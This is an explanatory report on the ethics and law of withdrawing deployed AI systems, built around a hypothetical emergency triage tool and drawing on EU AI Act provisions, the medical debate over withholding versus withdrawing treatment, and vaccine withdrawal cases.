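# Whether and when deployed AI systems should be withdrawn from use

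## What it means to withdraw an AI system

Withdrawing an AI system means ending its use after people have started using it, either for everyone or only for some users or tasks. Withholding a system means keeping it out of use from the start. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what remains after AI systems shut down, lists many reasons organisations withdraw them: political trouble, vendors leaving the market, action by regulators, public backlash, notable incidents and second thoughts about cost. A withdrawal can protect people from a system that harms them, but it can also take away something that was helping them, and sometimes it does both to the same people.

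Suppose a hospital bought an AI tool for its emergency department a year ago. A nurse enters each new arrival's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the tool ranks the waiting patients by urgency. Doctors see them in roughly that order. Over the past few months, some nurses have begun to suspect that the tool ranks certain patients too low, mostly older people with vague complaints. They have a handful of cases but no proof. Most patients seem to reach a doctor sooner than before. A second hospital is deciding whether to buy the same tool, and its managers have heard about the nurses' worry.

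Research on real triage tools supports both the hope and the worry. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that helped nurses identify patients who needed critical care more accurately and moved patients through the department faster. The columnist Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that these systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack and still fail the woman who says only that she is "just off". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York saw something similar in ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health advice to the public. They compared its advice on 60 patient scenarios with the consensus of physicians. It did well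 on clear emergencies such as stroke, but it underrated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. This result makes the nurses' suspicion credible, but it can't be used to estimate the hospital's error rate, because a consumer chatbot answering written scenarios is very different from a tool that nurses use beside real patients.

The second hospital can easily act on that suspicion by declining to buy the tool, and its emergency department carries on as before. If the first hospital removes the tool, it changes how its staff work and may make some patients wait longer. The equivalence thesis, a well-known position in medical ethics, holds that if withholding a treatment is permissible, withdrawing it is permissible too, all other things being equal. This would suggest that the first hospital needs no stronger justification for removing the tool than it would have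 needed a year ago for refusing to buy it. But the two hospitals' situations differ in many ways, and not all the differences favour keeping the tool, because the patients it may be ranking too low are in the first hospital's waiting room.

### Between full use and none

The first hospital has more choices than keeping the tool as it is or removing it. These are the main ones, from mildest to most drastic.

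| Measure | What it would mean for the triage tool | Who can usually take or order it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Staff learn that the tool may rank some patients too low, and go on using it | Vendor, hospital, regulator |
| Added safeguards | A nurse reviews every low ranking before it takes effect | Hospital; vendor, by changing the software; regulator |
| Restriction | The tool no longer ranks patients over 70 | Hospital, vendor, regulator |
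| Closure to new users | The vendor stops selling the tool; hospitals that have it keep it | Vendor, regulator |
| Suspension | The hospital switches the tool off while it looks into the cases | Hospital, vendor, regulator, court |
| Permanent removal | The hospital goes back to ranking by nurses alone, or buys something else | Hospital, vendor, regulator, court |
| Deletion | The vendor destroys the model, and perhaps the data behind it | Vendor, often under an order from a regulator or court |

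Only some of these measures are withdrawals. A warning or an extra check leaves the tool in full use. A restriction withdraws it partially, but completely for the patients over 70. Closure to new users is a form of withholding, since the second hospital cannot get the tool but the first keeps it. A suspension is a withdrawal that the hospital means to be temporary, but if no date is set for a decision, it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

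The milder measures are attractive because they keep the system's benefits, but they depend on people carrying them out. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid at one point switched to technology that let employees report false matches and told them to do so, but according to the complaint, it did nothing to make sure they did.

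The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required the company to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. The deployment in the complaint had ended three years earlier, so the order served to stop the company from starting again and to destroy what it had gained from the images. American regulators may use this remedy less in future. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that FTC commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions in March as "viewed as the more extreme measures".

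Even deleting a system does not restore the situation that existed before it. A year of rankings remains in the hospital's patient records, where a later tool might learn from them, and the staff may keep sorting patients by the system's categories. Frimpong calls such leftovers "AI debris". The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Ending the system did not undo their debts, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The evidence is weaker for subtler leftovers, such as habits of judgment. Frimpong also discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped because it marked down women, but concedes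 that nobody has documented whether it influenced the company's later hiring.

### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has two terms for what people would ordinarily call withdrawal. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 16 defines a recall as any measure that aims at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already made available to deployers. Point 17 defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended much of the Act in July, did not change either definition.

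So if the vendor "withdrew" the triage tool in the EU sense, the second hospital could no longer buy it, but the first would keep using it. Only a recall would remove it from the first hospital. For ordinary goods, EU law defines a recall as getting the product back from its end user. For AI systems, the definition also includes taking the system out of service or disabling it, which suits software because there is often nothing to send back. The definition fits consumer products less well because it refers to systems made available to deployers. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition of a recall therefore leaves out someone who talks to a chatbot at home.

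From here on, this report uses "withdrawal" in its wider everyday sense, to mean ending the use of a system, in whole or in part, for any kind of user. This includes what EU law calls "recall". In EU law, "withdrawal" is closest to closing a system to new users.

### Who can withdraw a system

The Act's names for the main parties are useful outside Europe too. The provider is the organisation that makes an AI system available, here the vendor, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work, here the hospital. A deployer can stop using a system on its own premises without anyone's permission, but its decision doesn't bind other deployers. For example, dozens of American police departments used PredPol, a program for predicting crime. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) notes that some places gave it up and others did not. A provider can often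 withdraw a system from all its customers at once. Regulators and courts can rarely turn a system off themselves, so they order providers and deployers to act.

EU law classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, in the list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and so places heavier duties on hospitals and vendors. In the European Commission's text, *Article 26* requires a hospital to suspend such a system and tell the vendor and the regulator if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. *Article 20*, also in the Commission's text, requires a vendor to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. Both duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage, and in most cases they will not cover a system already on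 the market by then unless its design changes significantly.

The European Commission's *Article 79* lets a national authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and restrict or prohibit the system if the company fails to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask for the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots. The July amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with the power to withdraw or recall them.

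Patients and nurses have none of these powers, although they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and report that a system typically ends through a decision "from above" after calls "from below". In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to assessment by humans. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen, and officials resisted. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. Of the 40 systems, 24 had ended by the time of the study, but this can't be read as a success rate because the researchers chose cases with good public documentation.

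Johnson and colleagues use the term "abandonment" for getting rid of a system because of its harms or potential harms, in contrast to repair, which improves the system and keeps it running. Their term also covers decisions never to build a system. That makes sense in a study of how campaigns succeed, but it groups together the choices facing the two hospitals, and the question here is whether those choices need the same justification.

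### Retirement and updates

Organisations withdraw many AI systems that nobody considers dangerous. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some American health systems are dropping AI tools because patients ignored them or because Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, had made them redundant. Providers also retire old models when a newer one does the job better or costs less to run. These are also withdrawals, and users may miss the products just as much, but the justification is different. A safety withdrawal is justified by a harm that continues for as long as the system stays in use, which can excuse very short notice, whereas a company that wants to save money can usually choose the date. In practice the motives mix, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one led to a withdrawal. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents,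 suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts lay behind some decisions that organisations explained in other ways.

An update can also feel like a removal. The product keeps its name, but the chatbot that someone has talked to every evening now writes differently or declines to do something it did last week. The nearest concept in the AI Act is "substantial modification", which means a change after release that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. An update could do neither and still remove what people valued. It is reasonable to call such an update a partial withdrawal, even if the provider does not.

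### Hosted systems and downloaded weights

An AI system can be far easier to withdraw than a car or a drug, or far harder, depending on whose computers it runs on. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes has to reach the owners and wait for them to bring their cars in, and some never do. When a regulator takes a drug off the market, pharmacies can stop selling it the same day, but patients still have packets at home.

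A hosted system runs on computers that the provider controls, and people use it over the internet, so the provider can switch it off for every customer at once. It can also switch it off for only one country or type of customer, and can usually turn it back on. Switching a system off quickly is valuable when it is doing harm, but hospitals where a triage tool works well can lose it at the same moment as the hospital where it does not. A withdrawal can also affect organisations that never dealt with the provider. If a triage vendor built its tool on a general-purpose model hosted by a larger company, and that company withdraws the model because of a danger unrelated to triage, the tool stops working too unless the vendor has a substitute ready.

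Other providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share copies. The provider can remove the file from its website, which stops some new users from getting it, but cannot recall copies that people already have. EU lawmakers took account of this in the July amendments, which banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The explanatory text suggests that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a platform or web interface, could follow up cases of misuse. It also says that when people get round the safeguards, providers are expected to make only corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source.

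A provider that publishes weights has to settle most of its doubts before release, because it cannot count on being able to withdraw the model later. A deployer, however, can stop using the model at any time. If the first hospital runs a downloaded model on its own server, the provider cannot switch the tool off, but the hospital's managers can, and a regulator or court could order them to.

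## Whether stopping a treatment differs morally from not starting it

Intensive care doctors regularly face both hospitals' decisions. They decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and days later they may have to decide whether to take the patient off it. Under nearly all professional guidelines, the two decisions need the same justification, but many doctors and nurses think that taking a patient off is worse. Doctors and philosophers have argued about this for more than thirty years, and most of their arguments also apply to hospital software.

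### What the equivalence thesis claims

Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012) state the equivalence thesis in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*. Under this thesis, other things being equal, doctors may withdraw a treatment if they could permissibly have withheld it, and may withhold a treatment if they could permissibly withdraw it later.

The claim only compares withholding a treatment with withdrawing it, so even someone who believes that doctors should never withhold or withdraw a ventilator can accept it. Opponents hold that doctors may sometimes withhold a treatment that it would be wrong to withdraw, even when nothing else has changed, because stopping requires stronger reasons than not starting. Both sides can agree that a doctor should stop a plainly harmful treatment, since the reasons are strong enough by either standard. They disagree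 about cases where the reasons are good enough for withholding a treatment but perhaps not for withdrawing it.

The thesis applies only "other things being equal", which means that the patient's outlook, the patient's wishes and the needs of other patients are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the treatment has begun. Few real cases meet this condition. A patient who has spent a week on a ventilator has usually got better or worse, so a doctor could accept the thesis and still find most withdrawals harder to justify. Wilkinson and Savulescu acknowledge this, and think it may be one reason why so many doctors appear to reject the thesis.

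Someone who accepts the thesis cannot cite the mere fact that an AI system is already in use as a reason to keep it, but can still cite reasons that have developed because people use it.

### Paula and Theo

Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, defend the thesis with two invented cases. In one, Paula is born at 23 weeks of pregnancy. Before the birth, doctors put her chance of survival at about 40%, and her risk of severe neurological impairment if she survived at 15–20%. With those odds, they would have withheld resuscitation if her parents had wanted that. But the labour was too quick for her parents to think it through, and they asked the doctors to do everything possible. A week later, after talking to their family, they ask for intensive care to stop. Paula's chances have not changed since birth, but the doctors refuse, saying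 they would stop only if her outlook were much worse.

The argument against the doctors assumes that Paula's treatment should depend on her interests and, within limits, on her parents' wishes. Her interests haven't changed, because her chances haven't. Her parents now want what they believe they would have wanted at birth if they had had more time. The other facts that might matter are also the same. Without intensive care she will probably die of her prematurity, and the doctors will be acting for her sake and will be responsible for their decision. If all this was enough to permit withholding intensive care at birth, it is enough to permit withdrawing it now. Even if a baby with a 40% chance of survival ought to have intensive care, this is no objection to the thesis, because withholding it at birth would then have been wrong too.

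The doctors' position also has some absurd consequences. If Paula's ventilator came loose by accident, they might feel free not to reconnect it, although they would refuse to disconnect it themselves. Wilkinson and Savulescu describe a similar case. Mr W has pneumonia and a rapidly progressing neurological disease. A consultant phones his wife, learns that he would not want intensive care, and decides against it, but comes back to find that a junior colleague has misunderstood the instructions and put Mr W on a ventilator. The consultant is now reluctant to take him off. Whether Mr W gets a treatment he would not have wanted thus depends on how long a phone call lasted, and it is hard to see why such luck should matter.

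Theo's case is more difficult. He is six months old and has a genetic disorder, which is being treated with a new, very expensive drug that is in short supply. The health service gives it only to infants who have no other serious illness. A month into the treatment, Theo stops breathing and suffers a brain injury that would have excluded him if it had happened before he started. His parents want him to stay on the drug, and his doctors are reluctant to stop it. Here the reason for stopping is that the drug is scarce and the service has rules for sharing it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that whether the service is justified in giving the drug to a child in Theo's condition doesn't depend on whether he has already started it.

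Many AI withdrawals are more like Theo's case than Paula's, because the people who lose the system want to keep it. A company that retires a popular model to free its computers for a newer one is in much the same position as Theo's health service. The objections to the thesis are also most plausible in cases like his.

### Whether stopping is an act

Ursin (2019), in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, concludes that withholding and withdrawing treatment are not generally equivalent and that medical guidelines need rewriting. One of Ursin's reasons is that a doctor who switches off a ventilator actively causes an outcome, while a doctor who never switches it on lets it happen. In a survey reported in *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon*, 75% of intensive care doctors found withdrawing treatment harder than withholding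 it, and the main reason they gave was that withdrawing is more active.

Wilkinson and colleagues have two replies. The first, that many ethicists and most legal systems count both withholding and withdrawing treatment as omissions, is weak. *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* (Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson, 2020) recounts the leading English ruling, on whether doctors could stop feeding a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that switching off a ventilator is a positive act, but declined to classify it as one because doing so would "introduce intolerably fine distinctions". That may be sensible for a legal system, but it doesn't show that switching off a ventilator is an omission.

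The second reply is better, because even if stopping is an act, someone still has to explain why that matters. Sanchini, Nardini and Boniolo (2014), in *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate*, retell an example by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. That conclusion goes a little too far. The example shows that an act isn't always worse than an omission, but the wickedness of both men may hide a smaller difference that would show up in other cases.

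An act can also be turned into an omission without changing anything that matters. Wilkinson and Savulescu describe ventilators with timers, developed because many interpreters of Jewish law believe that it forbids physical interventions that might hasten a death. When the timer runs out, the ventilator stops, and the doctors can decide not to restart it. Wilkinson and Savulescu compare this to a pump that injects a lethal dose of potassium once a day unless someone deactivates it. Nobody would excuse the staff on the grounds that they merely failed to deactivate it. Software makes this conversion very easy. If the triage tool's licence lapses every month, the hospital can end its use by doing nothing, but the effect on the patients in the waiting room is the same as if a manager had switched it off.

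McMahan (1993) draws a more useful distinction in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*. On this account, withdrawing aid counts as letting someone die if the aid was still in progress and needed further contributions from the person withdrawing it, and as killing if the aid was complete and self-sustaining. By analogy, a provider that stops running a hosted model ends its own contribution, while a provider that remotely disables a robot that works without its help takes away something already complete. If this is right, the objection from acts and omissions has little force for hosted systems, which are what most people use.

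Welie and ten Have (2014) point out in *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* that continuing a treatment is also something doctors do, and that it requires a medical reason and the patient's consent, just as starting it does. It would be strange to tell patients that a treatment has turned out to be harmful but must go on because it has begun. The same is true of the triage tool. Each time it ranks a patient, the hospital is using it, and the managers are responsible for that whether or not they ever decided to keep it.

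### Responsibility and prior claims

Ursin also argues that doctors who start a treatment take on a responsibility for the patient that they cannot simply give up. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that Theo's doctors were responsible for him before the first dose and would still be responsible after the last. Wilkinson and Savulescu add that doctors can have strong duties to people they have never treated. For example, an emergency doctor taking a stable patient's medical history can't ignore a patient in cardiac arrest who has just arrived by ambulance.

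These replies work for a hospital, which has duties to its patients with or without a triage tool. They work less well for an AI provider, which may have no relationship with its users until they sign up. A company that launches a companion chatbot probably takes on responsibilities to its users that it did not have when they were strangers, but these need not include keeping the chatbot running. If the chatbot is harming its users, the company's responsibility for them is a reason to withdraw it, and the company may instead owe them notice and help.

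Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that a special panel could decide about Theo's drug, since it isn't clear that a panel would have acquired a responsibility by starting the treatment. This is unconvincing, because any obligation created by starting the drug would belong to the health service, and moving the decision to a committee would not discharge it. There is a better answer to Ursin's further argument that withdrawal upsets the plans people have made around a treatment. When this happens, stopping has an effect that not starting would not have had, so other things are not equal.

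Sulmasy and Sugarman (1994), in *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?*, object to the thesis on different grounds. They argue that a patient who needs an effective treatment and is already receiving it has a claim to continue receiving it. In their example, infant twins Prima and Secunda have identical carbon monoxide poisoning, and the hospital has one free ventilator. The doctors in effect toss a coin, and Prima wins. Just after they connect her, before the ventilator has had any effect, the parents arrive and ask the doctors to give it to Secunda because she cries less. Sulmasy and Sugarman think the doctors should refuse, even though they could have chosen Secunda at the start. They explain this with a principle from the philosopher Robert Nozick about how people first come to own things. A much stronger need could outweigh Prima's claim.

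Harris (1994), in a reply with the same title, denies that Nozick's theory automatically favours whoever got there first. As Emmerich and Gordjin (2018) explain in *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?*, Harris also thinks that the example compares a fair decision with an unfair one. On his view, choosing between children by how much they cry is unjust whenever the parents arrive, so the doctors can refuse without giving any weight to Prima's head start. Emmerich and Gordjin then change the story so that the parents are there from the beginning, a junior doctor connects Secunda because she cries less, and a senior doctor arrives a moment later. If being first creates a claim, Secunda may be entitled to keep the ventilator, but if fairness matters instead, the senior doctor should probably toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems right, which suggests that Prima's claim in the original story came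 from the fair procedure.

McGee and Carter build a better version of the objection on this point in *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*. They observe that doctors can only withdraw what someone has already provided, so withdrawing a beneficial treatment always reopens an earlier decision, usually a fair one. Defenders of equivalence tend to imagine a newcomer who is more likely to survive than the patient on the ventilator. McGee and Carter reply that the newcomer's better chance might outweigh a moral difference between withholding and withdrawing, but this wouldn't show that there is no difference. When the two patients' chances are equal, there is no reason to reopen the decision.

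Cameron and colleagues hold that arriving first is morally irrelevant, and that strict equality would require tossing a coin even when one patient arrived before the other. But this doesn't quite answer McGee and Carter, who could say that a fair decision deserves some respect however the patients came to be in that order. Their objection has some force for scarce goods but much less for the triage tool, because the first hospital's use of the software doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The hospital also has a reason to reopen its decision, because it bought the tool before any nurse had noticed the suspicious cases.

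### How common the reluctance is

If these objections explain only some cases, much of the reluctance to withdraw may come from what Wilkinson and colleagues call withdrawal aversion, a nonrational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it. They suspect that it stems from status quo bias (an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are) and loss aversion (the tendency to mind a loss more than one would value an equal gain).

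Medical staff treat stopping a treatment differently from not starting it. A review cited by Wilkinson and Savulescu found that 28 of 29 guidelines and similar documents endorsed the view that the two are morally equivalent, but in a 1992 survey of 148 Swedish intensive care staff, only 37% saw no ethical difference. In an experiment, 125 American chest physicians each read one of two versions of a case, and they were twice as likely to continue a treatment of doubtful benefit as to start it. Wilkinson and Savulescu also ran a small survey of intensive care doctors in Oxfordshire about two patients who needed the same bed. If both patients were waiting, 83% of the doctors would admit the one with the better chance of survival, but if the patient with the worse chance already had the bed, only 9% would move that patient out.

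The public has mixed views. *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,067 people in the UK. Participants read about a medicine that helps people with a serious disease but is not cost-effective, so the money would do more good elsewhere in the health system. Of those who read that a public health agency might withhold the medicine from patients seeking it, 29.19% found this acceptable, compared with 18.26% of those who read that the agency might withdraw it from patients already benefiting. In a third group, a physician made the decision to withdraw, and 25% found it acceptable.

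In a fourth group, a physician withheld the medicine, but a programming error made that group's answers unusable, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would be the same for decisions at the bedside. When participants rated acceptability on a seven-point scale, the difference between withholding and withdrawing was not statistically significant, which suggests that the effect is modest. Large majorities rejected both withholding and withdrawing.

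In a second paper from the same survey, *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2025) report how participants rated eleven statements, worded in terms of either withdrawing or withholding. Overall, the wording made no significant difference. People were more troubled by withdrawing in two circumstances and by withholding in four, with no clear difference in the other five. For example, withdrawal was more acceptable when a treatment did not work, or when doctor and patient had agreed on it beforehand. No difference was larger than 0.4 points out of seven.

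One of the eleven statements was that it is acceptable to withdraw (or, for the other group, withhold) an effective treatment that is not cost-effective. The two groups gave almost identical answers, even though the detailed story had divided people from the same sample shortly before. A general aversion to withdrawal should have pushed people in the same direction each time. Strand and colleagues think people may sometimes prefer withdrawal because starting a treatment gives it a chance to work. Their results make it hard to treat public intuition as strong evidence against the equivalence thesis, but they also count against the view that everyone who resists a withdrawal is biased.

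### What the reluctance costs

Reluctance to withdraw treatment, whatever its source, does harm in two ways. The obvious one is that patients stay on treatments that do them no good, and in a full intensive care unit, they occupy beds that could be used to save someone else. Wilkinson and Savulescu roughly estimate that if doctors in England and Wales stopped treatment a day sooner for a quarter of the patients from whom they eventually withdraw it, they would free about 2,000 bed days a year. That would be enough for 400 more patients and might save up to 100 lives. The estimate assumes that the beds would go to people whom the units now turn away, and that admission would cut their risk of death by 25 percentage points.

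The less obvious harm is that doctors who expect to be unable to stop a treatment become more cautious about trying it, so some good treatments never start. Cameron and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients in the COVID-19 pandemic, John and Donald, who each have less than a 10% chance of survival. John is already on a ventilator. Donald's doctors refuse him one, although some are still free, because they fear a shortage in the coming days and don't think they could take a ventilator back. If they were willing to withdraw treatment, they could ventilate both men now and reconsider when the shortage came. This harm is hard to measure because there is no record of what an untried treatment would have done.

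Both problems can arise with AI. If a hospital's managers believe they could never remove a triage tool once staff were used to it, they may keep a harmful one for years or turn down a trial of a good one. These problems show that keeping a system in use is not automatically the cautious choice, but they don't prove that reluctance to withdraw is irrational. If withdrawing really were worse than withholding, doctors and managers might have to accept these problems in order to act rightly.

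### When other things are not equal

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that withdrawing and withholding treatment can differ morally when they differ in some other relevant way. They call this conditional nonequivalence and describe four kinds. They devised the list for medicine, and some of the kinds apply to AI better than others.

The first concerns prognosis. If Paula's chance of survival had risen during her week in intensive care, that would have been a good reason not to stop. But treatment can also show that it isn't working. Welie and ten Have consider withholding the riskier choice because it rests on prediction alone. For an AI system, the equivalent is data gathered since launch. The first hospital can compare the tool's rankings with what later happened to the patients, while the second must rely on other people's results. Such data can support keeping the tool or removing it.

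A family may be willing to forgo a treatment but unwilling to stop it once it has begun, and where the decision is mainly theirs, doctors should respect that preference. It is not decisive if the treatment seriously harms a child or if other patients need the resources. Similarly, an adult who would never have missed a companion chatbot may object to losing it. That objection deserves weight if the user bears the risks, and less if the chatbot endangers other people. This comparison does not fit the triage tool well, because patients did not choose it and may not know that it exists.

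Ownership can make stopping a treatment morally different from not starting it. A patient whose health service took back their artificial leg would have a complaint that a patient who never received one would not. A drug prescription does not entitle a patient to all future supplies, and patients do not own hospital ventilators. A household robot bought outright is like the leg, and a copy of a model's weights on someone's own computer may be too, depending on the licence. A subscription to a hosted chatbot is closer to the prescription.

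The last kind concerns bodily integrity. To remove a pacemaker from a patient who wants to keep it, doctors would have to restrain, sedate and operate on the patient, which is clearly worse than declining to implant it. The AI equivalent would be removing an implanted device, such as one that uses AI to turn a paralysed person's neural signals into speech. The match is imperfect, because the manufacturer might be able to disable the software without surgery, although the patient would still lose the speech. Withdrawing chatbots, triage tools or any other system outside the body doesn't raise this concern.

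### Three tests for bias

Wilkinson and colleagues propose several tests to help doctors tell withdrawal aversion from a good reason to continue treatment. In the equivalence test, a doctor imagines that a new patient arrives tomorrow with the same illness, outlook and preferences as the current patient. A doctor who would withhold the treatment from the new patient must, to be consistent, be prepared to withdraw it from the current one.

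For the triage tool, the newcomer would be another hospital with the same kinds of patients and the same knowledge. The second hospital does not qualify, because its managers have only heard about the nurses' worry. So imagine a third hospital whose managers can see everything in the first hospital's records, including the shorter waits and the handful of suspicious cases. If it would be right for them not to buy the tool until someone had reviewed those cases, the first hospital's managers should be prepared to suspend it, unless they can name a relevant difference between the hospitals. One such difference might be that the third hospital's nurses rank patients by themselves every day, while the first hospital's nurses have not done so for a year and might make more mistakes at first. Having already paid for the tool would not count, because the money is gone either way.

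In the "if I'd only known" test, the doctor imagines having known, before the treatment started, everything that has since come to light about the patient, and considers whether it would have been right to withhold the treatment then. To apply the test to the triage tool, the managers imagine having known, when they bought it, about the shorter waits and the older patients with vague complaints. Perhaps they would still have bought it, but with a rule that a nurse must check every low ranking. In that case the test supports adding the rule now rather than removing the tool. If they would have turned it down, they should be prepared to withdraw it.

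The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a better triage tool came out last month. The managers would refuse the old one to a newcomer today, but they would still have been right to buy it a year ago, when there was nothing better. The equivalence test is the better guide to what to do now, because it takes account of the alternatives that now exist. The backward-looking test helps determine whether the new evidence about the tool would by itself justify a change.

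The escalation reversal test is for treatments that come in degrees. It adapts the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect status quo bias. A doctor who is unwilling to reduce a patient's treatment first considers whether to increase it. If not, the doctor imagines that the patient is already receiving the higher level and considers whether to reduce it to the actual level. A doctor who would neither increase the treatment nor reverse the increase may be favouring whatever is already in place. A hospital could run the same check if it used a triage tool only for adults and had decided against extending it to children. Its managers would imagine that the tool already covered children and consider whether to stop using it for them.

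## Vaccine withdrawals and the harm that caution can do

When a health agency stops a vaccine, it can count the people the vaccine has injured, but nobody will ever know exactly who would have escaped the disease if vaccination had continued. A doctor who stops a treatment, by contrast, usually knows which patient will bear the consequences. The agency can therefore easily overlook the harms of precaution, which come from removing something useful to avoid a risk it carries. In the best-known case, these harms may have been thousands of times greater than the harm that prompted the withdrawal.

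### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants and young children. US regulators approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, on 31 August 1998. By the following July, there were 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction that is occasionally fatal. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999, and by then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, put the risk at one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* estimates it at one in 12,000.

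In the United States, rotavirus killed 20 to 60 children a year, and Bhan and Green consider the withdrawal prudent there. In Africa and Asia, it killed about 500,000 a year. Children there had never had RotaShield, and the American withdrawal in effect withheld it from them. Plans to test the vaccine in poorer countries stalled, and the World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for children everywhere until 2009. Bhan and Green think the failure to test and use RotaShield in those countries may have led to millions of deaths.

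A rough calculation shows why. In *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, Patel, Clark and colleagues (2012) studied 158 low- and middle-income countries, which had about 124 million births a year and nearly all of the world's 453,000 annual rotavirus deaths. If every infant in those countries had received RotaShield and one in 10,000 had developed the obstruction, there would have been about 12,400 cases a year. Patel and colleagues assume that a quarter of cases are fatal in the poorest regions. If that were true everywhere, the vaccine would have killed about 3,100 children a year. It would still have saved more children than it killed if it had prevented one in a hundred rotavirus deaths.

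Nobody could have done this calculation with much confidence in 1999, because there was too little evidence of how well RotaShield worked in poor countries. Later rotavirus vaccines protected children less well there than in rich countries. But the two numbers are so far apart that there was a strong case for at least testing the vaccine. The ethicist Weijer argued that the benefits of testing it in developing countries far outweighed the risk, and *Human-animal chimeras for vaccine development* endorses this view.

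This argument depends on the assumption that a death from withholding the vaccine counts as much as a death the vaccine causes. If so, a health minister who refuses the vaccine is not playing safe, because the minister is as answerable for the children who die of rotavirus as for those who die of the obstruction. The opposing view is that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which is one way to understand the medical maxim "first, do no harm". An article in The Conversation points out that the maxim is trivial unless it forbids harm even when it would bring a greater benefit. For example, a surgeon may not take a healthy person's heart and lungs, even to save two patients who need transplants. The article also gives two reasons to doubt the distinction between causing and allowing harm. It may be a psychological quirk that comes from a wish to avoid blame, and it can be hard to apply,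 as when deciding whether governments caused or only allowed the violence that followed when COVID-19 lockdowns trapped women with violent partners.

The surgeon is a poor model for vaccination because the healthy person gains nothing from the operation and the surgeon knows who will die. An infant who receives a rotavirus vaccine in a country where the disease is common becomes more likely to survive, and nobody can tell in advance which infants the vaccine will harm. Someone can therefore believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it and still support the vaccine, as long as each child who receives it can expect to gain. The distinction between causing and allowing harm matters more when some recipients can expect to lose, as may have been true of some young adults in 2021.

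### The AstraZeneca suspensions

*Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) describes how European authorities responded to reports in early March 2021 of blood clots in people who had recently had AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, knew of 22 cases among 3 million vaccinated people, no more than it would have expected without the vaccine, but several countries suspended the vaccine on 15 and 16 March. The German authorities had noticed seven cases of one specific type of severe clot, in the veins of the brain, among 1.6 million vaccinated people, which was significantly more than normal. On 18 March the EMA confirmed that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots, and some countries resumed using it. On 7 April the agency listed unusual clots with low blood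 platelets as a very rare side effect, but maintained that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

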